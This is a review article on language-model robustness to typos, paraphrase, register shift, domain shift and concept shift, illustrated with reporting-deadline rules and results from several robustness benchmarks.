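# Robustness of language models to domain and register shift, compared with paraphrase and noise

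## How do noise, paraphrase, register shift and domain shift differ?

A language model's robustness is the degree to which it keeps giving correct answers when its input differs from the text its developers trained or tested it on. A language model is a program that predicts text from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large and mixed body of writing, mostly from the web, from which it picks up general knowledge of language and many facts (pretraining). Many then train it further on a smaller set of examples for one task or field (fine-tuning). After that, its parameters normally stay fixed, so newer facts have to reach it through the input. A common way to supply them is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and has the model answer from the passages it finds.

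The literature often mixes the different ways in which inputs can depart from the familiar. In *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, a survey of evaluation methods, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class both altered phrasing and typing errors as noisy input, and also count paraphrasing among adversarial attacks. Such grouping is harmless for some purposes. It becomes a problem when the same class includes a misspelt question and a question about another regulator's rules, because the misspelling should not change the answer but the change of regulator may well do so.

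### One rule in six versions

Take a standing rule, "The unit must report any loss of equipment within 24 hours", and ask how much time it allows.

| Change | Text | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The unit must report any loss of equipment within 24 hours. | 24 hours |
| Noise | The unti must reprot any los of equip ment within 24 huors. | 24 hours |
| Paraphrase | The unit has 24 hours to report any equipment it loses. | 24 hours |
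| Register shift | Units shall submit notification of materiel loss NLT 24 hrs after occurrence. | 24 hours |
| Domain shift | A bank must notify its regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. | 36 hours |
| Concept shift | The unit must report any loss of equipment within 72 hours (the amended rule). | 72 hours |

Noise damages characters but leaves the wording intact. A paraphrase changes the wording, but a reader would still place both sentences in the same kind of document. The staff version belongs to a different situation, a headquarters giving orders, and differs from the original in terminology and grammar. It uses "materiel", the military word for equipment, and "NLT", which stands for "not later than". It also replaces "must" with "shall" and the verb "report" with "submit notification of". Either change can be made without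 the other. "The unit must report any loss of materiel within 24 hours" changes little besides the terminology, while "Units shall submit notification of equipment loss not later than 24 hours after occurrence" has the register of an order without the special terms. Both of these intermediate versions are needed to find out which change causes a model's errors.

Rewriting can also change the meaning accidentally. The words "after occurrence" mean that the deadline runs from the loss itself, whereas the original leaves open whether it runs from the loss or its discovery. The difference doesn't affect the question in the table, but it matters a lot if a radio disappears on Monday, the unit notices on Wednesday, and someone asks whether a report on Wednesday evening is late. Noise carries a similar risk, since a scanner that misreads one character can turn 24 into 21 and make the answer wrong.

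Test designers therefore have to check that the right answer is still right after the change. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a framework for making small changes to existing test items, used GPT-4o to write the changed versions and discarded those with more edited characters than the change required. The changes range from spelling to style. One turns "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer". For the classification tasks, four annotators then labelled each changed item without seeing the original label, and the team dropped items that had become ambiguous.

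The bank's rule in the table is a simplified version of *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*, which three US regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) issued. It differs from the military sentence in nearly every respect, including who reports, to whom, about what, and when the deadline starts running. Canada has a different deadline from the US. *Technology and Cyber Security Incident Reporting* (2021), an advisory from the Canadian financial regulator OSFI, requires a report within 24 hours. A system that carried "24 hours" over from military orders would be wrong about an American bank and, by luck, right about a Canadian one.

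Canada also has a real example of concept shift, in the opposite direction from the worked example. When the 2021 advisory replaced the 2019 one, the time limit for reporting fell from 72 hours to 24, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *OSFI announces new requirements for reporting technology and cyber incidents*. The new text also dropped words such as "material" and "significant" from its criteria, which the firm reads as lowering the threshold for reporting. A bank that asked in 2020 whether it had to report a certain outage might get a different correct answer to the same question today.

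### The input and the right answer

Statisticians describe the same differences with two probability distributions. Let x be an input and y the right answer to it. The joint distribution of inputs and answers splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs. P(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given input, so in a sense it is the task. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) is a review that sorts studies by the kind of shift they examine. It distinguishes covariate shift, where only P(x) changes, from cases where only P(y | x) changes and from full shift, where both change.

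Noise, paraphrase and register shift are covariate shifts by design. Each replaces an input x with another input x′ that has the same right answer, so a model that has learned the task should answer both alike. When a rule is amended, the right answer to an identically worded question can change, for example from 24 hours to 72, which is concept shift. Terminology is unsettled. The review calls this label shift, whereas *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" only for a change in how common each answer is and "concept shift" for a changed P(y | x). The second usage is preferable because it distinguishes the two events. Under it, a help desk that starts to receive far more questions about 24-hour rules than about 72-hour ones is seeing label shift, because the mix of answers has changed but the rules have not.

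Domain shift does not fit neatly into any one of these classes. It often changes only P(x), as researchers commonly assume, but it can also change the right label for the same input. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Adding the domain to the input fixes this. "Mascara review: it doesn't run" has the same right label everywhere, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift, which is easier to handle. Similarly, "How long do we have to report?" has no single right answer until the input includes the institution and, as the Canadian case shows, the date.

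Without such information, the problem has no general solution. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this is because the change happens outside the learning procedure, and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. A model trained only on the 24-hour rule cannot infer the 72-hour rule, however well it handles typing errors.

### Where a change enters a system

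What counts as the input depends on the system. A model answering from its parameters alone receives only the question, so an amendment made after training can change the correct answer without changing the input, which is a full concept shift. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested this with questions on statutes amended after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT-5.1, without search or supplied documents, reached the correct outcome in about 40% of cases, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Guessing would have done about as well on outcomes, since many of the questions had only two possible ones. The models rarely declined to answer.

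Legal amendments can cause errors even when they are old enough to appear in the training data. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all twenty cases on two areas of settled contract doctrine, but only seven of the ten that depended on a 2018 amendment and related recent case law. The paper's tentative explanation is that the larger volume of older case law outweighs the newer rule. Ten cases is a small sample, and the design cannot rule out that these ten were simply harder.

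If the input includes the text of the rule, the amendment becomes a change in P(x). The correct answer to "the rule allows 72 hours; how long is there?" is 72 both before and after the amendment. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental law enforcement, takes this approach by presenting the same case facts once with the original provision and once with an altered one. The model has to work out whether the alteration affects the outcome, which tests whether it relies on the supplied text rather than its memory.

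When a system receives a document with a question, the shift can be in the question, in the document, or between the two. FailSafeQA, a benchmark on financial documents, tests faults in the question and in the document separately. With RAG, problems can also arise in searching the collection or from its contents. Suppose a soldier asks "How long have I got to tell someone I lost my radio?" and the governing order refers to "materiel loss NLT 24 hrs". The two share almost no words, so the search may miss the order before the model has read anything. The collection may also hold both the old and the new version of a rule. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues found that outdated retrieved documents led a model to abandon correct answers, and that stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models.

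Most benchmarks cannot detect errors of this kind. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. The model answers in 44 of them cite statutes, but only 9 benchmarks record which version of the statute an answer relies on, and none grades a model on the version.

The word "shift" is also a problem because it implies a known starting point. A register that is new to a benchmark may already be familiar to the model. The pretraining data for most large models are not public, so an outside tester cannot establish that staff orders or bank filings are rare in them. The 2022 review calls this "assumed shift".

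### Register in linguistics, "domain" in machine learning

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including its communicative purposes. They describe a register by identifying its situation, finding the words and structures that are frequent in it, and using the situation to explain why they are frequent. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other. By the same reasoning, a staff order uses "shall" and fixed abbreviations because its readers have to act on it quickly and be certain of the deadline. Biber and Conrad distinguish register from dialect, which depends on who is speaking; genre, which concerns the conventional structure of complete texts; and style, which reflects the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period.

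Many linguists define domain by subject. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, notes that the domains of the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, are broad subject fields, and he uses "register" only for language that varies with its use. Under these definitions, a bank's letter to customers about a data breach and its report to the regulator on the same breach share a domain but differ in register. Two staff orders, one on lost rifles and one on medical supplies, share a register but differ in topic.

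Register shift and domain shift partly overlap. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, describes a school of linguistics in which three variables determine register: field (the type and domain of the discourse), tenor (the relation between writer and audience) and mode (the channel and the organisation of the text). Because field includes subject matter, an experiment that shifts register while preserving meaning has to hold field constant and vary tenor and mode.

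Machine learning uses "domain" far more loosely. The 2022 review finds no precise definition, only collections of texts that differ in topic, style or both, such as telephone calls, biomedical texts and material from GitHub. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), Plank calls the term overloaded and complains that work on domain adaptation rarely asks how the domains differ. The reason is partly practical. Wettig, Lo and colleagues recount in *Organize the Web* (2025) that early pretraining collections combined sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and books, and each source counted as a domain. Sources differ in topic, terms, register and difficulty all at once, so if a model scores lower on bank filings than on Wikipedia, the score alone does not show which difference is responsible.

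Wettig and colleagues show that at least two of the strands, topic and format (a page's style, intent and venue), vary almost independently on the web. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. Topic and format scored about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that one label carries no information about the other and 1 means that each determines the other. The team also used an algorithm to group the pages by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. These groups matched topic at 0.46 and format at only 0.13. The team tested only one embedding model, but the result suggests that a large change of register might look small when embedding distance is used to measure severity, that is, how strongly a perturbation changes a text.

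Human labels are also unreliable. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), three annotators per item labelled 9,100 sentences by genre and topic, with little agreement. For studying register shift, comparing a text with its rewrite in another register is therefore safer than comparing separate sets of documents that someone has labelled "formal" and "informal".

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Pairs also permit a finer measurement. Suppose a model answers ten questions about reporting rules in plain English, then the same ten in staff register:

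| Original version | Staff version | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 1 |

The model gets seven of the ten questions right on both the original and the changed inputs, so its accuracy drop, the original accuracy minus the accuracy on the changed inputs, is zero. Its flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes, is 50%. The accuracy drop subtracts gains from losses, while the flip rate counts both. An officer who asks one of the two questions that went from right to wrong gets no benefit from the two that went from wrong to right.

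Real models show the same pattern. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed models of the Llama 2 and Yi families by storing their parameters at lower precision. Accuracy moved by no more than 2% on seven tasks, yet up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Gains and losses nearly cancelled because wrong answers are less stable, since the model usually prefers them to the runner-up by a narrower margin. With one compression method, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct answers on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. These experiments changed the model rather than the text, so they show that steady accuracy can hide many changed answers, but they don't measure how often rewording flips an answer.

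Published flip rates are not always comparable. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would make the rate in the example 40%. Including those changes raised their MMLU figures by 43% in relative terms. Otmakhova and colleagues also count changes in correctness. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another study of compression, counts every change in the top answer.

A flip rate that counts every changed answer needs no answer key, so a firm can easily compute it on its own documents. It needs a baseline, though, because many models vary when asked the same question twice. If 6% of answers flip after a paraphrase and 5% flip on a plain repeat, the paraphrase has had very little effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the options of a multiple-choice question with simply repeating it, and found that reordering clearly changed answers more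 often than repetition only for gpt-6-luna.

When a rule is amended, a low flip rate is a bad sign, since a model that still answers "24 hours" after the change to 72 has a flip rate of zero and is wrong. With domain shift, there are usually no pairs to compare, so researchers use the source drop and the target drop instead. The source drop is a model's score in its own domain minus its score in the new one. The target drop compares the model's score in the new domain with that of a model trained for that domain.

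## How much do typos and paraphrases lower accuracy?

On general-purpose tests, a realistic number of typos lowers a language model's accuracy by roughly two percentage points. An ordinary paraphrase usually lowers it by less than five points, and for several models by almost nothing. Researchers have also reported much larger losses, but most of these come from heavily corrupting the text, reporting only the worst of several edits, or using rewordings that replace technical terms as well as everyday words.

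Early studies deliberately looked for changes that make models fail. PromptRobust, a benchmark of such adversarial prompts published by Zhu and colleagues in 2023, altered characters, words and whole sentences in task instructions. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: changes to words did the most damage. Results of this kind are a poor guide to everyday input, because an attacker picks the most harmful edit available, while an ordinary user's errors are arbitrary. Most later studies make changes that an ordinary user might make, and make them to the question instead of the instructions.

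### The size of the paraphrase drop

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. They tested 34 models, from BLOOM 560M to Mistral Large, on every version. They then built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by picking one wording per question at random, and compared each model's score on the original wording with its 1,000 mixed scores. On MMLU, the original score was above the range of mixed scores for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one.

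These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size. MMLU contributes about 14,000 questions to this comparison, so random effects of wording largely cancel out. If a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong depending on the wording, the mixed scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A loss of either half a point or ten points would therefore put a model clearly outside its range.

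The paper does not report an average drop, but a rough range can be estimated from its other figures. The 34 models averaged 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. On the original wording, they averaged 58.5% if every benchmark counts equally, or 54.7% if every question does. The drop is therefore about 4.5 points if the 54% weights benchmarks equally, and about one point or less if it weights questions equally. Six of the models also pull the average drop towards zero. They scored around 24% overall, with nearly identical results on each benchmark, as a program that always chose the same option would. Paraphrasing cannot lower such a program's accuracy, and these six may well include most of the five "stable" models on MMLU.

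Model rankings hardly changed across wordings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so the original wording is mostly enough to tell which model is better. But on average, models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions across the six wordings. This is higher than the flip rate for a single paraphrase would be, because six wordings give an answer more chances to change.

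### Changing the words or the sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes vocabulary and grammar together. To separate the two, Kostić and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write two versions of each test item, one with synonyms and one with the same words in a different construction, such as passive instead of active. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.72 points on average and the new constructions by 1.64. Strong models did no better. GPT-5 mini lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with new constructions, and Qwen3 235B lost 9.4 and 1.9. Synonyms lowered scores in almost every case, but the grammatical changes had more mixed effects. On AMEGA, a set of open clinical questions, five of the 23 models did slightly better after the grammatical change.

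The 7.72-point drop is probably larger than everyday synonyms would cause. In the paper's example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting also changed the answer options. "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, so replacing them at least shifts the terminology and arguably damages the question. Even a psychology student might hesitate over the new wording. The grammatical version left the options unchanged.

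Results on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, support the same explanation. There the team told the rewriting model to keep the answer phrase intact, and the gap between synonym and grammar changes almost closed. On a score that measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one, synonyms lowered the result by 3.38 points and grammar changes by 2.72. SQuAD also differs from MMLU in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the loss on MMLU came from changing terms.

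### Typing errors

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes one small change at a time to a text. The paper gives early results for four of these changes on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Tran changed only the questions, not the answer options.

| Change | Example | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic typos | "Whaft best describeSS skin?" | 2.30 |
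| Repeated characters | "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" | 1.88 |
| Confusable words | "off" for "of" | 0.85 |
| Extra whitespace | doubled spaces | 0.34 |

Tran does not name the models behind these averages, which come from a larger study still under way, but they agree fairly well with a test on named models. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) simulated QWERTY typing errors and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4). On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, swapping two letters by 1.9 and running two words together by 1.0. The team left the numbers in the problems unchanged so that the correct answers stayed the same.

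In the same study, accuracy barely changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell steeply. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30.5 to 39.7 points in the worst cases. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%. A reader can recover "reprot" from its context, but not a word with three wrong letters.

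The number of edited characters was a poor measure of severity. When edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Two studies that both report "10% typos" may therefore have run tests of very different severity, partly because of how models split words into pieces.

### Noise and paraphrase in the same experiment

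Typo and paraphrase figures from different studies are hard to compare because the models, questions and scoring also differ. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their word-level edits include typos, split and merged words, extra spaces and the deletion of small words such as "the". Their padding edits add stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. For each model and benchmark, they used the result for the most harmful edit in each group, then averaged these results across the benchmarks.

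| Model | Worst word-level edit | Worst padding | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Noise lowered accuracy more than paraphrase did for every model, and paraphrase did almost no harm to any model except GPT-5. The word-level figures seem to overstate the loss a typical user would see, because each is the largest loss from several edits. In a separate run with Claude Opus 4.5, three of the most harmful word-level edits lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for the worst edit.

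The paraphrase figures, by contrast, may understate the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording can make a question easier by standardising its language. People who reword a question in a hurry may do it less tidily. The 34-model study also used machine-written paraphrases, so the same caution applies to its results.

It is unclear how much reasoning helps. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B on 164 maths problems with its thinking mode off and on. Thinking eliminated the 7.3-point loss from randomly replaced letters and cut the loss from letters replaced with neighbouring keys from 6.8 points to 1.8. For Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4. The two tests used different edits and tasks, and a model has more opportunity to detect a misreading in a maths problem than in a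 multiple-choice question about a fact. Studies also disagree on whether closed models are more robust than open ones. *GSM-Noise* (2026) found closed models more robust than the open Llama and Qwen series on noisy maths problems, but in the table above, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning lost as much as the open models.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are the most recent leading models in these direct comparisons of typos with paraphrases. The models that have since replaced them may lose different amounts of accuracy.

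Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, made a different comparison, and their result seems at first to contradict the ranking in the table. They compared rewording (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes of presentation (reordered sentences, bullet points and an added irrelevant sentence), using ten models on maths problems and on questions that require combining several documents. To match the two types of change for severity, they sorted the altered questions into ten bands by edit distance and drew equal numbers of each type from every band. Rewording changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did. It changed the answer more often in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and method.

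There is no real contradiction, since none of the presentation changes damages characters, and the study counts changed answers, not lost accuracy. The size of the gap is also sensitive to the choice of models and judge. It shrinks to 11.1 points without the Qwen models. It was about one point on Qwen2.5 14B, a model held out of the main analysis as a check, in the settings where the team expected a clear gap. When a second judge model re-marked a sample of the answers, its marks agreed only moderately with the first judge's and showed a positive gap in only 20 of 36 combinations.

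Some of the apparent sensitivity to paraphrase may come from faulty paraphrases. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote them and one with 7 billion checked them, whereas fixed rules produced the presentation changes and preserved every number. If the smaller model garbles a maths problem and the checker misses it, the right answer changes, and the agent can look unstable for answering the new problem correctly. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), which includes a test on security logs, has a similar weakness. Random character errors at a 10% rate lowered performance by less than 5%, and rewording lowered it much more, but the rewording could also introduce misleading context.

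### Flips behind a stable average

Swapping confusable words, such as "of" and "off", lowered accuracy by only 0.85 points in Tran's test, or about ten questions out of 1,172. Yet each model changed around fifty answers. One model correctly chose wind as the option that is not a form of precipitation, but switched to snow when "of" became "off". Other answers changed from wrong to right, which offset some of the losses.

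The baseline rate of changed answers, measured by repeating the same question, can be high. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed, even though they had set the models to choose the most likely word at every step. Tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculation caused these changes.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with such chance flips by measuring probabilities instead of single answers. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question and left the question unchanged. Each model answered every question twenty times without the filler and twenty times with it, spread over ten different fillers. Suppose that adding filler lowers a model's accuracy on one question from 90% to 60% and raises it on another from 40% to 70%. The model's mean accuracy stays the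 same even though its accuracy on each question has changed by 30 points. They call the average size of these changes, in either direction, instability. They also report the average drop in accuracy among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Chance alone would push both measures above zero, so they compared random batches of filler-free answers with each other and subtracted the apparent effect.

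On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the results were as follows, in percentage points after the accuracy column.

| Model | Accuracy without filler | Mean change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
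| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

With filler added, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.2 points on average, which would count as robust in a conventional report, but it lost 15.9 points on the worst tenth of questions. The affected questions also differed between models. The correlation between different models' changes was 0.00, so a firm cannot use a list of one model's fragile questions to protect another. A model's inconsistency on a question without filler modestly predicted whether its score would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

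The models in the table ran without reasoning, or with as little as they allow. When the team asked the older gpt-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. A small amount of reasoning also brought gpt-5.4 close to gpt-5.5, though accuracy on some questions still dropped sharply at the highest setting. These models are newer than those in the typo and paraphrase tests, but the experiment changed only what came before the question, so we can't use it to estimate how much accuracy they would lose if the question itself were misspelt or reworded.

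### Do paraphrases expose memorised questions?

A model may score lower on a paraphrased benchmark because its understanding is weak, or because it memorized the benchmark's answers during training and the new wording makes them harder to retrieve. If memorization is the cause, the original score was too high and the paraphrased score is closer to the model's real ability. A bank that runs the model on its own unpublished documents should then expect the lower score, but has no particular reason to expect rewording to lower it further.

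Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that paraphrasing lowered the scores of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on ARC, and considers this consistent with memorised test items. The drop is just as consistent with weak understanding. Lunardi and colleagues looked for evidence to distinguish these explanations and found that more models tended to do better on the original wording of older benchmarks, which have had more time to leak into training data. With only six benchmarks, the correlation of −0.33 is not statistically significant, and they offer memorisation as a conjecture.

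In the study of synonyms and grammar, scores fell more for larger models than for smaller ones on MMLU, but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. Larger models may have memorised more of MMLU, which is a widely copied exam. Another possible explanation is that the smallest models had little accuracy to lose on MMLU, where one scored 13.3%.

A better test makes the same changes to questions that the model is unlikely to have memorised. Hu and colleagues did this with GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes names and numbers, and GSM1k, which contains newly written problems in the same style. They tested typing errors as well as rewrites that imitate speech or speech tidied by a dictation program. If memorisation fully explained the losses in accuracy, they should almost vanish on GSM1k.

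| Mean accuracy drop (points) | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of typing error | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Speech-style rewrites | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.1 |

For the rewrites, 79% of the loss remained on the new problems in GSM1k, so memorisation can explain at most about a fifth of it. The rewrite closest to a paraphrase, which tidies the wording but keeps the order of the clauses, lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on GSM1k. The loss from typing errors was less than half as large on GSM1k. Memorisation may explain more of this loss, although a difference of 1.5 points is small compared with the variation between models and runs.

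The experiment with meaningless filler is also evidence that memorisation is not the full explanation. The filler left the benchmark question's wording unchanged, so a model that had memorised the question could still have recognised it, but its answers changed.

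## What happens when the register changes but the meaning does not?

Asking a question in a casual or polite tone usually lowers a model's accuracy less than typing errors do. Stiff official prose often lowers it more. The loss is larger when the system must first search for documents. When small models answer medical questions without a search, replacing technical terms with everyday ones makes little difference on average, though it can ruin individual answers.

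### Five ways to rewrite a question

The fullest comparison is by Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*. They took questions from four public sets. PopQA and EntityQuestions contain short, tidy questions about people, places and works, while MS MARCO and Natural Questions contain searches that people typed into Bing and Google. The team changed the questions in five ways:

| Change | Rewritten question | Original |
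|---|---|---|
| Less formal | Yo, do you know who wrote Intensity? | Who is the author of Intensity? |
| Less readable | In what location was the establishment of FC Utrecht initiated? | Where was FC Utrecht founded? |
| More polite | May I kindly inquire which music label represents Time in Place? | What music label is Time in Place represented by? |
| Typos | What is Rembrandt faumous for? | What is Rembrandt famous for? |
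| Round-trip translation | What company is producing HMS Blankey? | Which company is HMS Blankney produced by? |

GPT-4o mini wrote the first three kinds, using three different prompts for each of 5,000 questions per set. To add typos, a program gave each word a 20% chance of having an added, missing or wrong letter. For round-trip translation, another program translated each question into Afrikaans and back.

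The "less readable" rewrites had to score below 60 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The original question about FC Utrecht scores about 66 and the rewritten one about 19, mostly because of "location", "establishment" and "initiated". The prompts specified passives, nouns in place of verbs and excessively formal phrases, so these rewrites shift towards the register of official documents, while the "less formal" ones shift away from it.

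Each question then went to a RAG system that gave the model five passages. The team tested two retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, with nine open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion). Under the main score, answer match, an answer is right if it contains the reference answer word for word. The relative drops below are averages over the nine models with ModernBERT.

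| Relative drop in answer match (%) | PopQA | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 33.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Typos | 20.6 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Less readable | 18.2 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
| Less formal | 11.9 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| More polite | 8.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 9.8 |

These drops are relative, so they look larger than the percentage-point drops in accuracy used elsewhere. Round-trip translation lowered answer match on PopQA from about 51% to 33%, or 17 points. In the formality test on MS MARCO, the models matched the reference answer for only about 18% of the original questions, so a relative drop of 19.4% is about 3.5 points.

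Typos lowered scores more than any of the three register changes on PopQA, but less than each of them on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO figure for readability is probably a little too high, since Qwen2.5 32B has an original score of 28% there while the other eight models score between 20% and 22%. Without that entry, the average drop is 12.3%.

### Does the ranking hold up?

Round-trip translation does the most harm on every question set, but this does not necessarily show that paraphrase is worse than a change of register, because translation can also corrupt names. HMS Blankney, a real warship, became "HMS Blankey", and a search for the misspelling may find nothing useful. Michael Jack, born in Folkestone, came back from Afrikaans as Michael Jacques. Such errors are especially harmful in PopQA and EntityQuestions, which consist almost entirely of questions about named things.

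To check whether the rewrites kept their meaning, two annotators examined 250 of them and judged that 87% to 100% would still have the same answer, depending on the question set and the kind of change. However, for typos and translations, they rejected a name only if more than two of its characters had changed, so "Blankey", which has lost one letter, would pass. The check therefore can't show how much of the loss came from damaged names, and the translation results are poor evidence about ordinary paraphrase, which leaves names unchanged.

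The annotators also found that 10% of the casual rewrites on Natural Questions no longer had the same answer. Answer match on that dataset dropped by 10.5%, and faulty rewrites could explain a good part of that drop, although the checked sample was small. Polite rewrites sometimes changed the question too. One MS MARCO query asked in what form animals store complex carbohydrates, but the polite version asked how they store them. A correct answer to the polite version might describe the liver and muscles without naming the substance.

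The scoring method makes an even bigger difference. Answer match marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently from the reference, so the team also had GPT-5 mini judge the answers of one model, Qwen2.5 72B.

| Relative drop for Qwen2.5 72B (%) | PopQA, answer match | PopQA, judge | MS MARCO, answer match | MS MARCO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 33.7 | 35.6 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
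| Typos | 19.3 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Less readable | 16.3 | 19.4 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| Less formal | 10.7 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| More polite | 7.4 | 6.8 | 16.6 | 1.8 |

On PopQA, where most answers are a name or a short phrase, the two methods agree closely. On MS MARCO, the drop for casual questions shrinks from 20.7% to 4.1%, which is less than the drop for typos. Most of the apparent harm there probably came from correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. Exact match, a still stricter score that allows no extra words, fell by 41% on average across all the experiments, compared with 16.5% for answer match. Much of that difference may reflect longer answers, since Cao and colleagues note that the polite questions sometimes made the models wordier.

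With the judge's marks, the ranking becomes more consistent. Casual and polite questions lowered Qwen2.5 72B's score less than typos did on all four sets. Official-sounding questions lowered it more than typos did on three of them: 13.1% against 5.6% on Natural Questions, 10.6% against 5.3% on MS MARCO, and 13.2% against 10.5% on EntityQuestions. On PopQA, typos did slightly more harm.

Small differences in this ranking mean little, because the team drew a separate sample of questions for each change of register, and only typos and round-trip translation share a sample. On PopQA, the models answered 64% of the original questions in the formality sample but only 51% in the typo sample, so the casual rewrites started from easier questions. The order of the milder changes also depends on which model writes them. When Llama 3.1 70B rewrote 500 PopQA questions, politeness lowered Qwen2.5 7B's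 answer match by 13.9% and informality by 11.9%, the reverse of the order with GPT-4o mini. Official prose still lowered it the most, by 25.6%.

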